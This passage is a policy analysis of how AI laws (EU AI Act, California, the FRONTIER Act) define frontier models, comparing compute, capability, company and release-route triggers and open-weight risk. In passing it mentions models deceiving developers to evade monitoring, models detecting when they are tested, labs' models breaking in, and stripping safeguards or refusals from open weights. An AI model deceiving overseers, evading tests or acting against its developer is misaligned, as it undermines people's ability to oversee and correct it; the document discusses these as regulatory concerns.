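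The same recital excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. In the Commission's view, this exclusion doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The tables therefore give "probably" for Model A and "probably not" for Model B.

There are also two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system is put into service, which Pistillo takes to mean before staff start using it for real work. The other covers models and systems built and used solely for scientific research. To separate this from product development, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, which treats scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to deceive in order to study deception would be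 exempt, but an agent that makes the company's chips run faster would not.

The analogy helps with easy cases, but Pistillo concedes that it is weaker for others, since some pure science projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery made out of curiosity may end up in the next product. A company could call much of its internal use scientific, but it would struggle to claim science as the *sole* purpose of a model it also intends to sell.

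If the company plans to sell Model A in Europe, much of this dispute matters less, because the safety duties for such a model cover its whole life cycle, including development. The dispute matters most for a model the company never intends to release.

Whether an internal model counts as placed on the market also affects what the authorities receive. Kwon and Casper accept the argument from Recital 97, but write that the Commission would mainly get a high-level safety framework for an internal model, because the Code requires detailed model reports only for models placed on the market. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if the recital makes an internal model count as placed on the market, the provider should owe the detailed report as well.

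### What regulators learn about internal risk

California requires large frontier developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Most governments get less than this, and the requirement creates a written record that might later prove false. But Kwon and Casper point out that the law requires only summaries, not test results, methods or logs, and gives the state no independent way to check the summaries.

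Incident reports and whistleblowers can fill part of the gap. A report to the state must indicate whether the incident involved internal use, and large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to raise concerns. These protections apply to people whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so they may not cover an engineer on another team who notices something alarming. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

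The FRONTIER Act, which came after Kwon and Casper's study, would go further. It would keep the quarterly summaries but drop the word "extensively" from the requirement that safety frameworks cover the decision to use a model internally. For the largest companies, a licensed independent organization would assess internal use as well as releases. The organization could see unredacted records and the company's systems. It would have to report at least every six months, and again within seven days if new abilities or major changes to a model invalidated its earlier conclusion. This is a much better way to keep up with changing systems than a quarterly summary that the company writes about itself.

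The bill also counts some internal events, including loss of control of a frontier model, as critical safety incidents even if no one is hurt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The July bill includes them if they materially increase catastrophic risk. Smaller frontier developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, but they would not have to report regularly on internal use.

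None of the six rules requires a company to wait before using a new model internally. A company could choose to wait, say, two weeks before using each new frontier model for research aimed at making AI more capable. That would allow some testing before the company uses the model to help build its successor, but it would do little about changes the company makes to the model afterwards. If the FRONTIER Act passed and a large developer wrote such a wait into its safety framework, the law would require the developer to observe it, and an outside auditor would check each year whether it had.

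## Arguments for each trigger and for combining them

Whether a law should pick out models by capability or by release route depends partly on facts about misuse that nobody has measured well. A simple formula shows which facts matter. When a company releases a model, the harm to expect from outsiders who misuse it is roughly:

expected harm = h × n × f × t

The hazard, h, is the average harm that one ill-intentioned person would do with the model in a year if no safeguard stopped them. The release reaches n such people, f is the chance that safeguards fail to stop a given one of them, and access lasts t years.

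The table uses invented numbers and an invented unit of harm. Suppose legislators want to cover every release with an expected harm above 100.

| | Weak open model | Strong hosted model | Strong open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard (h) | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill-intentioned people reached (n) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that safeguards fail (f) | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Years of access (t) | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
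| Expected harm | 10 | 40 | 5,000 |

The hosted model reaches more people because an app is easier to use than a download, but its provider stops most of them and closes their accounts within months. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, so f is 1. Five years is a guess at how long an old model stays useful to attackers.

Only the strong open model is over the limit. A route rule that covers all open models catches it, but also catches the weak one, which is a false alarm. A compute rule covers both strong models (assuming for now that compute tracks hazard), so its false alarm is the hosted model. A joint rule, which covers a model only if it is open and also above the compute threshold, makes no errors. But small changes to the numbers overturn this result:

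| Assumption | Route rule | Compute rule | Joint rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers as above | 1 false alarm | 1 false alarm | No errors |
| Hosted safeguards fail 10% of the time | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | No errors | 1 miss |
| 2% chance that the hosted model's weights leak to the public | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | No errors | 1 miss |
| An equally strong open model is already available | 2 false alarms | 2 false alarms | 1 false alarm |
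| The strong open model took little compute to train | 1 false alarm | 1 miss, 1 false alarm | 1 miss |

If hosted safeguards fail 10 percent of the time, the hosted model's expected harm rises to 200. A failure rate of 5 percent is enough to reach the limit. A 2 percent chance of a leak adds 0.02 × 5,000, or 100, to the original 40, and the total reaches the limit when the chance of a leak is 1.2 percent. A joint rule therefore makes sense only if the big labs guard their weights extremely well, yet it would exempt them from any duty to do so. In the fourth row, the new open model adds perhaps 1 percent of its 5,000, because attackers could already download an equally capable model.

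The table counts all errors equally, but the miss in the last row allows 5,000 units of harm, while a false alarm means a company has to run some tests. A rule that covers a model if it is open *or* above the compute threshold has no misses in any row, but it has one to three false alarms. It would also cover every small model that a student uploads, so legislators could impose only light duties under it.

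California's legislature narrowed the coverage of SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* recounts that the May version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The final version dropped the performance test, which guarded against missing more efficient models, and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which kept cheaper models out.

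The formula gives zero for a model that no outsider can use, which is wrong if the danger is that the company loses control of the model. It also ignores the benefits of a release, including help for defenders.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make the most careful case for using compute as a trigger, though they don't claim that it measures danger well. More compute lowers a model's loss (roughly, its error in predicting text), lower loss usually brings more capability, and more capability usually brings more risk, but none of these relationships is exact. Compute's advantages are mostly practical. A company can estimate it before training starts and with little effort, and a developer that cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. A compute threshold also tends to cover companies that can afford to run tests.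 Heim and Koessler put the hardware cost of a training run at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, at 2024 prices.

They argue that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome duties. Crossing a compute threshold should oblige a company to notify the authorities and test the model. It can also justify precautions such as guarding the weights, which the company may drop if the tests go well. The test results should determine any lasting restrictions. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before carrying out a full ecological risk assessment.

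The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also treats compute as a filter, and argues for testing large models even if smaller ones looked harmless, because some abilities seem to appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Critics answer that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. All-or-nothing scoring may still be appropriate for weapons, because instructions that are only nearly right don't produce a working weapon.

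Supporters of compute thresholds also object to the cost of replacing them with capability tests. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the California veto, points out that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would mean thousands of expensive evaluations of models that obviously have none. Many startups couldn't afford this, though large companies could.

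What should count as training compute is harder to settle. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute and rarely more than 14 percent. That was reasonable in 2024, but by mid-2025 industry observers were putting the share of compute spent after the main run at 10 to 20 percent and expected it to grow. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. They would also adjust for techniques that save compute:

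- for distillation and similar reuse of an existing model, a saving of up to about tenfold
- for expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one, a saving of 20 to 76 percent
- for a model that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer, a saving of about a hundredfold

The distilled model from the discussion of European law used 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the Union's threshold. With a tenfold adjustment, it would count as 5 × 10^25, five times the threshold. This adjustment is promising but rough. Pistillo and Villalobos admit that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, and regulators would first have to know that a developer had used distillation. Heim and Koessler list external verification among compute's strengths, since cloud companies can measure a customer's usage without seeing the model, but no government has set up such a check yet.

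### Ball's case against compute thresholds

Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in 2024 that compute thresholds work against the AI industry's ordinary incentives. Banks mostly want to grow even though American law regulates large banks more heavily than small ones, whereas AI developers want to reduce compute because it is a cost, whether or not anyone regulates them. Ball's example is an open model from Cohere that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about an eighteenth of the parameters.

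Ball then poses a dilemma. If regulators keep raising the threshold, the law covers only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it unchanged, the law eventually covers much of the industry.

Heim and Koessler reply that better algorithms are normal progress rather than evasion, and that progress is gradual enough for regulators to adjust the threshold. They don't say that regulators should always raise it. Cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, since more small firms cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Transformer defends a rising threshold as a way to spot dangerous abilities when they first appear, and deliberately leaves aside what to do once those abilities spread to smaller models.

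That omission matters because a model is no less dangerous when someone finds a cheaper way to build it. A rising threshold can give early warning of a new ability, but a law needs some other trigger for the cheaper models that follow, unless society's defenses have improved by then. Ball is right about this. The claim that the largest companies can be left to test their own models looks weaker now that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged break-ins by their models. Ball was also willing to keep reporting duties for the largest training runs, which is much of what Heim and Koessler want from a threshold.

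### Capability and use as triggers

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether lawmakers should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks". A capability threshold comes closest to doing this, since it measures something near h. Besides its cost and late timing, though, such a threshold gives companies a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider such incentives "quite perverse", especially while the public depends on the labs for most of what it knows about dangerous abilities.

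This seems the best objection to using capability alone, but the answer is fairly simple. Regulators can base the duty to test on compute or spending, which a company can't change by not testing, and then use the test results to decide what else the company must do.

Others would regulate what people do with AI. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) compare large pickup trucks driven at 10 miles an hour by careful adults with small Fiats driven at 90 by inexperienced teenagers. The trucks are more powerful, but the Fiats are more dangerous, and traffic law sensibly applies the same speed limit to both. They want developers to disclose what data they trained a model on, so that outside raters can judge which uses the model is suited to. They would keep compute as a secondary trigger for closer scrutiny of that data.

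Rules on use work well when a hospital buys a diagnostic model trained on patients unlike its own. They do much less to prevent catastrophes. Police can enforce speed limits because they can see the cars, but nobody sees what someone does with a downloaded model, and a person planning a biological attack is already breaking the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's tendency to deceive arises in training, which rules on use don't cover, and that users can hardly detect it. Such rules can also apply very broadly. Under a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, a business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement.

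### Regulating large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their main example against model triggers is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released in September 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. It almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold, even though OpenAI was plainly at the frontier.

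Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal an algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model that crosses a threshold. A company trigger covers all of these dangers, and nobody has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. It would also have covered Model B in the earlier comparison, since the company that trained it had already spent heavily on Model A.

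Companies could try to split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators have long experience with such tricks, and that with so few firms at the frontier an attempt would be obvious. They acknowledge that they have no very good answer to dangerous models from smaller developers. At Heim and Koessler's prices, $1 billion would pay for the hardware time of 14 training runs of 10^26 operations. Salaries and failed experiments would add a great deal to that cost, but a well-funded lab could still train a strong model, publish it and stay below the spending threshold. A company trigger is therefore better suited to internal use and theft than to open weights.

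### Why publication might need its own rule

The main argument for a rule on release is that publishing weights makes mistakes permanent. Suppose tests suggest that a new model is harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that it is as hazardous as the strong models above. If the developer publishes the weights, the expected harm is 0.05 × 5,000, or 250. If it hosts the model instead, notices the problem and withdraws access after a month, the expected harm is 0.05 × 4,000 × 0.02 × 1/12, or about 0.3. The same test results can therefore justify a hosted release but not an open one.

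In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) apply this conclusion to a whole system of safety thresholds. They write for Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models, so the argument doesn't come only from closed labs. They think an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, and that testers should judge it by the most a skilled attacker could get out of it after further training. One competent team can strip the safeguards and post the result for users who lack that skill.

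With the invented numbers, the expected harm is 40h from a hosted model and 5,000h from an open one. It reaches 100 when h is 2.5 for the hosted model and 0.02 for the open model, so the threshold for open models is 125 times lower. The real ratio could be very different. With these audience sizes, the open threshold should be lower as long as safeguards, monitoring and account closures prevent more than three-quarters of the harm that the hosted model's 4,000 ill-intentioned users would otherwise do.

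Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. If they are right, a rule on publication addresses misuse and accidents, and a law needs another provision for models that act against their own developers.

### The case for open weights

Defenders of open weights can accept all of this. Their strongest argument concerns marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. If attackers can already download an equally good model, blocking another one puts some burden on researchers and businesses while protecting almost nobody.

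Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, used this reasoning when it published its Inkling models in July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company says it ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. Even these versions did no better on weapons and hacking tasks than open models already available. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

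That test works well for a single release, but over many releases the baseline rises. If each new open model adds 10 percent to the total risk and every developer compares its model only with the last one, each release looks tolerable, yet after 12 of them the risk has more than tripled (1.1^12 is about 3.1). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this kind of accumulation. The choice of baseline also matters in judging OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, and leading Chinese open models did about as well as gpt-oss-120b. The new model added little to what people could already download, but open models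 as a group had come close to the best closed models on that test. Developers should compare new models both with current alternatives and with a baseline fixed at an earlier date.

Open weights also help safety research. Researchers found they could disable a model's refusals by changing a single direction in its internal activity, and Thinking Machines credits this and similar findings to people who could study the weights directly. Open weights also help defenders, because a hospital or bank can run an open model on its own machines and search its software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair vulnerabilities.

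The argument about competition is plausible but harder to quantify. Open models let small firms build on expensive training that someone else has paid for, and they keep a few closed labs from controlling who may use the technology. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) found few studies of the economic value of open AI models and had to infer it from related fields such as open-source software. One econometric study projects that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent of national GDP in the long run.

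Whether a powerful open model helps defenders more than attackers probably depends on the kind of attack. A company can install a software patch within hours, although many don't. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer. The same model could therefore reduce the risk from hacking but increase the risk from pathogens, which is a reason to set separate thresholds for each.

### "Monitor, then act"

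In 2024 the US government chose to wait and prepare. President Biden's executive order had asked for a study of open weights, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, carried out. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restrictions at the time, and too little to rule them out in the future.

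The agency proposed that the government collect evidence on open and closed models, compare it with thresholds set in advance for each risk, and act when a threshold was crossed. Possible actions ranged from better filters against fraudulent emails to a ban on publishing certain weights. Officials would also track what the agency called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. If open models usually take nine months to catch up, officials who see a dangerous ability in a closed model in January have until about October to respond before restrictions on weights become much less effective.

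The plan depended on monitoring that the NTIA said the government didn't yet have the capacity to do. Özcan and colleagues write that by the summer of 2025 the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order, was leaning toward making the United States a leader in open models, with no enforceable rules specifically for them. The 2026 review then exempted open models altogether.

That review could supply part of what the NTIA wanted. Tests of the best closed models are a good early indicator of what open models will soon be able to do, and the government now runs such tests for hacking. But the reported framework doesn't set a level of closed-model ability at which officials would start to examine open models. Adding one wouldn't restrict anyone today, and it would give officials time to prepare before open models reach that level.

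### Testing first, then duties by route

Most of these triggers have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use them for different purposes. Regulators can use compute or company spending to decide who must run tests, the test results to judge how hazardous a model is, and the release route to decide what the developer must do about it. If a model is good at hacking, a company that hosts it might have to check the identity of heavy users and monitor their requests. A developer that wants to publish the same model might have to show that it stays below a stricter limit even after testers remove its safeguards.

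Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones along these lines. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights because even a maliciously modified version poses an acceptable risk. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages access, and in the red zone it suspends release. The FRONTIER Act's clause on releasing weights includes a small part of this design, but it requires a report and sets no stricter limit.

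This design works only if someone tests the model before publication, in the form an attacker would use. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a low score is weaker evidence than before. Regulators also need the power to add efficient models that fall below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can. Without that power, this design has the same gap as the joint rule in the last row of the table.

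### Staged release and tiered access

In a staged release, a developer uses several release routes in sequence instead of choosing one. Thinking Machines suggests starting with API access for a small group, then opening monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Another possible stage is hosted fine-tuning, where customers adapt the model with their own data while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The company, which sells such a service called Tinker, says this preserves most of the benefits of openness. But hosted fine-tuning doesn't help people who need to work offline or researchers who need to look inside the model.

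Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in a similar sequence, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access and offered an API, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Murati seems to favor deciding case by case. She was at OpenAI in 2019, when the company withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse (Axios, *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, 2026).

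The benefit of staging depends on what developers learn between stages and whether they are willing to stop. Monitoring an API reveals how careless or impatient people misuse a model, but a patient attacker can wait for the weights. Defenders gain more from the delay, provided they get early access and use it to fix things. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet worked out what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping. Unless a developer commits to stopping conditions in advance, staged release can end up only delaying full release.

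Staging is also voluntary. Thinking Machines' *Inkling* (2026) reports 41 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens, which implies that the main training run took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above Europe's threshold but only about a ninth of California's, so none of the American state laws would have required the tests the company chose to run.

Tiered access limits who may use a model, rather than how its developer releases it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes three tiers. Anyone could use and download systems meant for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register to use more capable systems, and only vetted organizations could use the most capable, whose weights would stay private. Assessors would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record, and the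 highest rating would decide the tier. This "or" rule should miss few dangerous systems but restrict some harmless ones.

The proposal would have independent bodies assign the tiers, with an international organization setting common criteria. This would be difficult because providers would need reliable identity checks, researchers without a famous employer would need a fair way to qualify, and governments would have to agree on what belongs in the top tier. One developer outside the system can also make the top tier ineffective by openly releasing a model that belongs in it. Özcan and colleagues, who favor a tiered approach themselves, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

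### Duties on hosts and cloud providers

Governments can also regulate the companies between a developer and its users. NTIA suggested that officials could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites or offer them only in certain cases. Heim and Koessler support requiring large cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, since such a rule affects only a handful of firms. Hosts could also refuse to run models that someone has modified to help with attacks.

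These duties work best for very large models. Few people own the hardware to run a model with a trillion parameters, so most users rent it from providers, who can check their identities. For an open model, this lowers both n and f in the formula. The effect shrinks as developers compress models to fit on smaller machines, and it has always been weak against states with their own data centers.

Hosts also have to recognize banned models, even after someone has renamed them, fine-tuned them a little or merged them with others. Developers can embed a fingerprint in the weights so that a host can trace a copy to its source, but Tse and colleagues report that such signals are harder to preserve once people can alter the weights. A host that relies on file names and labels will mostly catch customers who haven't disguised their models. To catch the rest, it would have to test suspicious models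 itself or monitor what its customers do with them, and many businesses choose open models to avoid such monitoring.

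## Measurements of training compute, capability and the lag of open models

A compute threshold is a good filter only if the most dangerous models also take the most compute to train. An exemption for open models does little harm if they stay far behind closed ones. Data from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both conditions.

### Models above the thresholds

By about mid-2025, developers had disclosed 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. Another 22 were probably below that level, but Epoch couldn't rule them out. Using Epoch's data from the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 and none above 10^26. The mid-2025 list has two models above 10^26, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a speculative 1.5 × 10^26). Eight others have no numerical estimate, so more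 than two may have exceeded 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch estimates it. If a developer reveals a model's size and the amount of training data, Epoch can use the 6 × N × D formula. If the hardware is known, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed achieved during training, and the training time. For example, 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. At 30 percent, the total would be about 2.3 × 10^25.

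When neither kind of information is public, Epoch infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because they are based on that assumption.

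### Compute and capability since 2025

Single benchmarks go out of date quickly because new models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many of them into one scale, and Epoch uses their method for its Capabilities Index (ECI). They assume that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, such that:

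score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If the slope is 4, a model half a unit more capable scores 88 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They didn't use training compute in the fit, so the index is a fair way to test how well compute predicts capability. Epoch AI gives both figures for some models:

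| Model | Released | Route | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Hosted | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Hosted | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Hosted | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Hosted | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
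| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but their scores are too close to tell apart. If the estimate for Grok 4 is five times too high, Grok 4 still took about 17 times as much. California's threshold covers Grok 4 but, on these estimates, not GPT-5, which scored slightly higher. All four open models in the table fall below the lower European threshold.

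Training compute still affects capability. GPT-5 has the highest score in the table and used 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came out almost six months later, when developers had better methods. If the same lab trained two models at the same time, the one with more compute would probably be better. But a law has to cover models from different labs and years, and across those models compute and capability are only loosely related. Eight open models in Epoch's data used between 4.0 × 10^24 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and their scores range from 141 to 148. That 7-point difference is nearly as large as the 8-point gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

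Outsiders can't test the relationship between training compute and capability for the newest closed models, because Epoch has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The index also measures general ability rather than danger. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's models, for example, do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that uses images. A model with an ordinary ECI score could therefore be unusually good at breaking into computers.

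### How a fixed threshold ages

GPT-4 was trained with about twice the compute at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Twenty-six months later, DeepSeek published an update of R1 that took a fifth as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 16 points higher. If GPT-4 was capable enough to need safety testing, the updated R1 was too, but the threshold covers only GPT-4.

Estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given ability is falling range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, according to *The Closing Window* by Barnett (2026). The lower figure is more common. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses it to calculate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of the period) in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three such estimates, which imply that the compute needed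 halves every six to eight months.

The threefold figure mostly reflects improvements in the main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements to later training contribute a further factor of three a year, which would make the combined gain about ninefold a year.

The 60-fold estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI development. For each of several capability levels, the analysis measures how fast successive models lowered the minimum compute used to reach that level. The result depends on a few models and on subjective weights, and the analysis excludes closed models without good compute figures. In a discussion of the analysis, a commenter points out that the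 compute needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year at three capability levels that the most unusual models don't affect.

At the other extreme, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a fall of only 1.6-fold a year if the size of the model and its training data stay the same. That is a useful measure of improvements in algorithms, but a developer trying to catch up can also use better data and copy from stronger models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the gains. It puts the overall fall at several-fold a year, and possibly tenfold or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

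The broader estimates are more relevant to a regulator, who is concerned with how little compute someone needs to reach a dangerous ability by any means. The table applies four rates to Model A, the earlier example trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute for the same ability after two years | Falls below California's 10^26 after | Falls below the EU's 10^25 after |
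|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 7.8 × 10^25 | 18 months | 6.4 years |
| 3-fold | 2.2 × 10^25 | 8 months | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 4 months | 16 months |
| 60-fold | 5.6 × 10^22 | 2 months | 9 months |

At every rate, a developer can match Model A within two years without reaching California's threshold. The cost falls faster than the compute needed, because chips also get cheaper. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the hardware time for Model A costs about $140 million. If the compute needed falls threefold a year and a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, matching Model A two years later costs about $8 million.

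Training compute at the frontier has been growing about 4.5-fold a year. If that continues, the largest training runs will grow from 2 × 10^26 FLOP to about 4 × 10^27 in two years, or 40 times California's threshold.

Small developers may gain less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, a new network design and a better balance between model size and data. Both save more compute in larger runs. This might slow the spread of strong models to hobbyists, but it does little to keep thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 effective, since a developer just below them is still doing a very large run and so gets the larger savings.

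### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little compute. Suppose a model with 40 billion active parameters took 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and then generates 10 million attempts at practice problems, each 10,000 tokens long, or 10^11 tokens in all. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter and training on it takes about six, so the total is 8 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^11, or 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Some developers use a much larger share for this stage, but a compute threshold counts only the operations and not what the model learned from them.

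Z.AI said that its open model GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company advertised the new model's cyber abilities. If the extra training leaves a model's total training compute below the threshold, its legal status stays the same even if it has become much better at hacking.

Compute spent on each answer can also substitute for training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that in mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the usual compute per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Few people would pay for that routinely, but an attacker might need only one good answer. Barnett points out that using dangerous amounts of compute this way may require large clusters, which governments could monitor. The limit set by hardware is loosening,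 however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

The ECI hides the effect, because Epoch gives a model the same score whether it ran with low or high reasoning effort. The laws ignore compute at the time of use as well:

| Does it count toward the threshold? | EU AI Act | California (SB 53) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | Biden's order (revoked) |
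|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Training the original model in distillation | No | Unclear | No | Not addressed |
| Answering users | No | No | No | No |

Adding the compute used to answer questions to the total would be hard, because a developer can't know in advance how much customers will use on each question. Testers can handle this better by giving the model plenty of compute and seeing what it can do.

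### How far open models lag

Researchers usually measure the lag as the time between an open model's release and the release of the first closed model that scored at least as well. If an open model released in June matches a closed model released in February, the lag is four months.

| Test | Measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| ECI | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
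| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | June 2026 | 3.4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI's short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
| AISI's simulated network attack | July 2026 | Almost 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch's cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months (GLM-5.3) |

The two ECI figures come from Epoch AI, and the figure below them comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). General indexes may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions.

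The cyber results are more relevant to catastrophic harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025 and had since narrowed. Epoch's later figure of 6 to 7 months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

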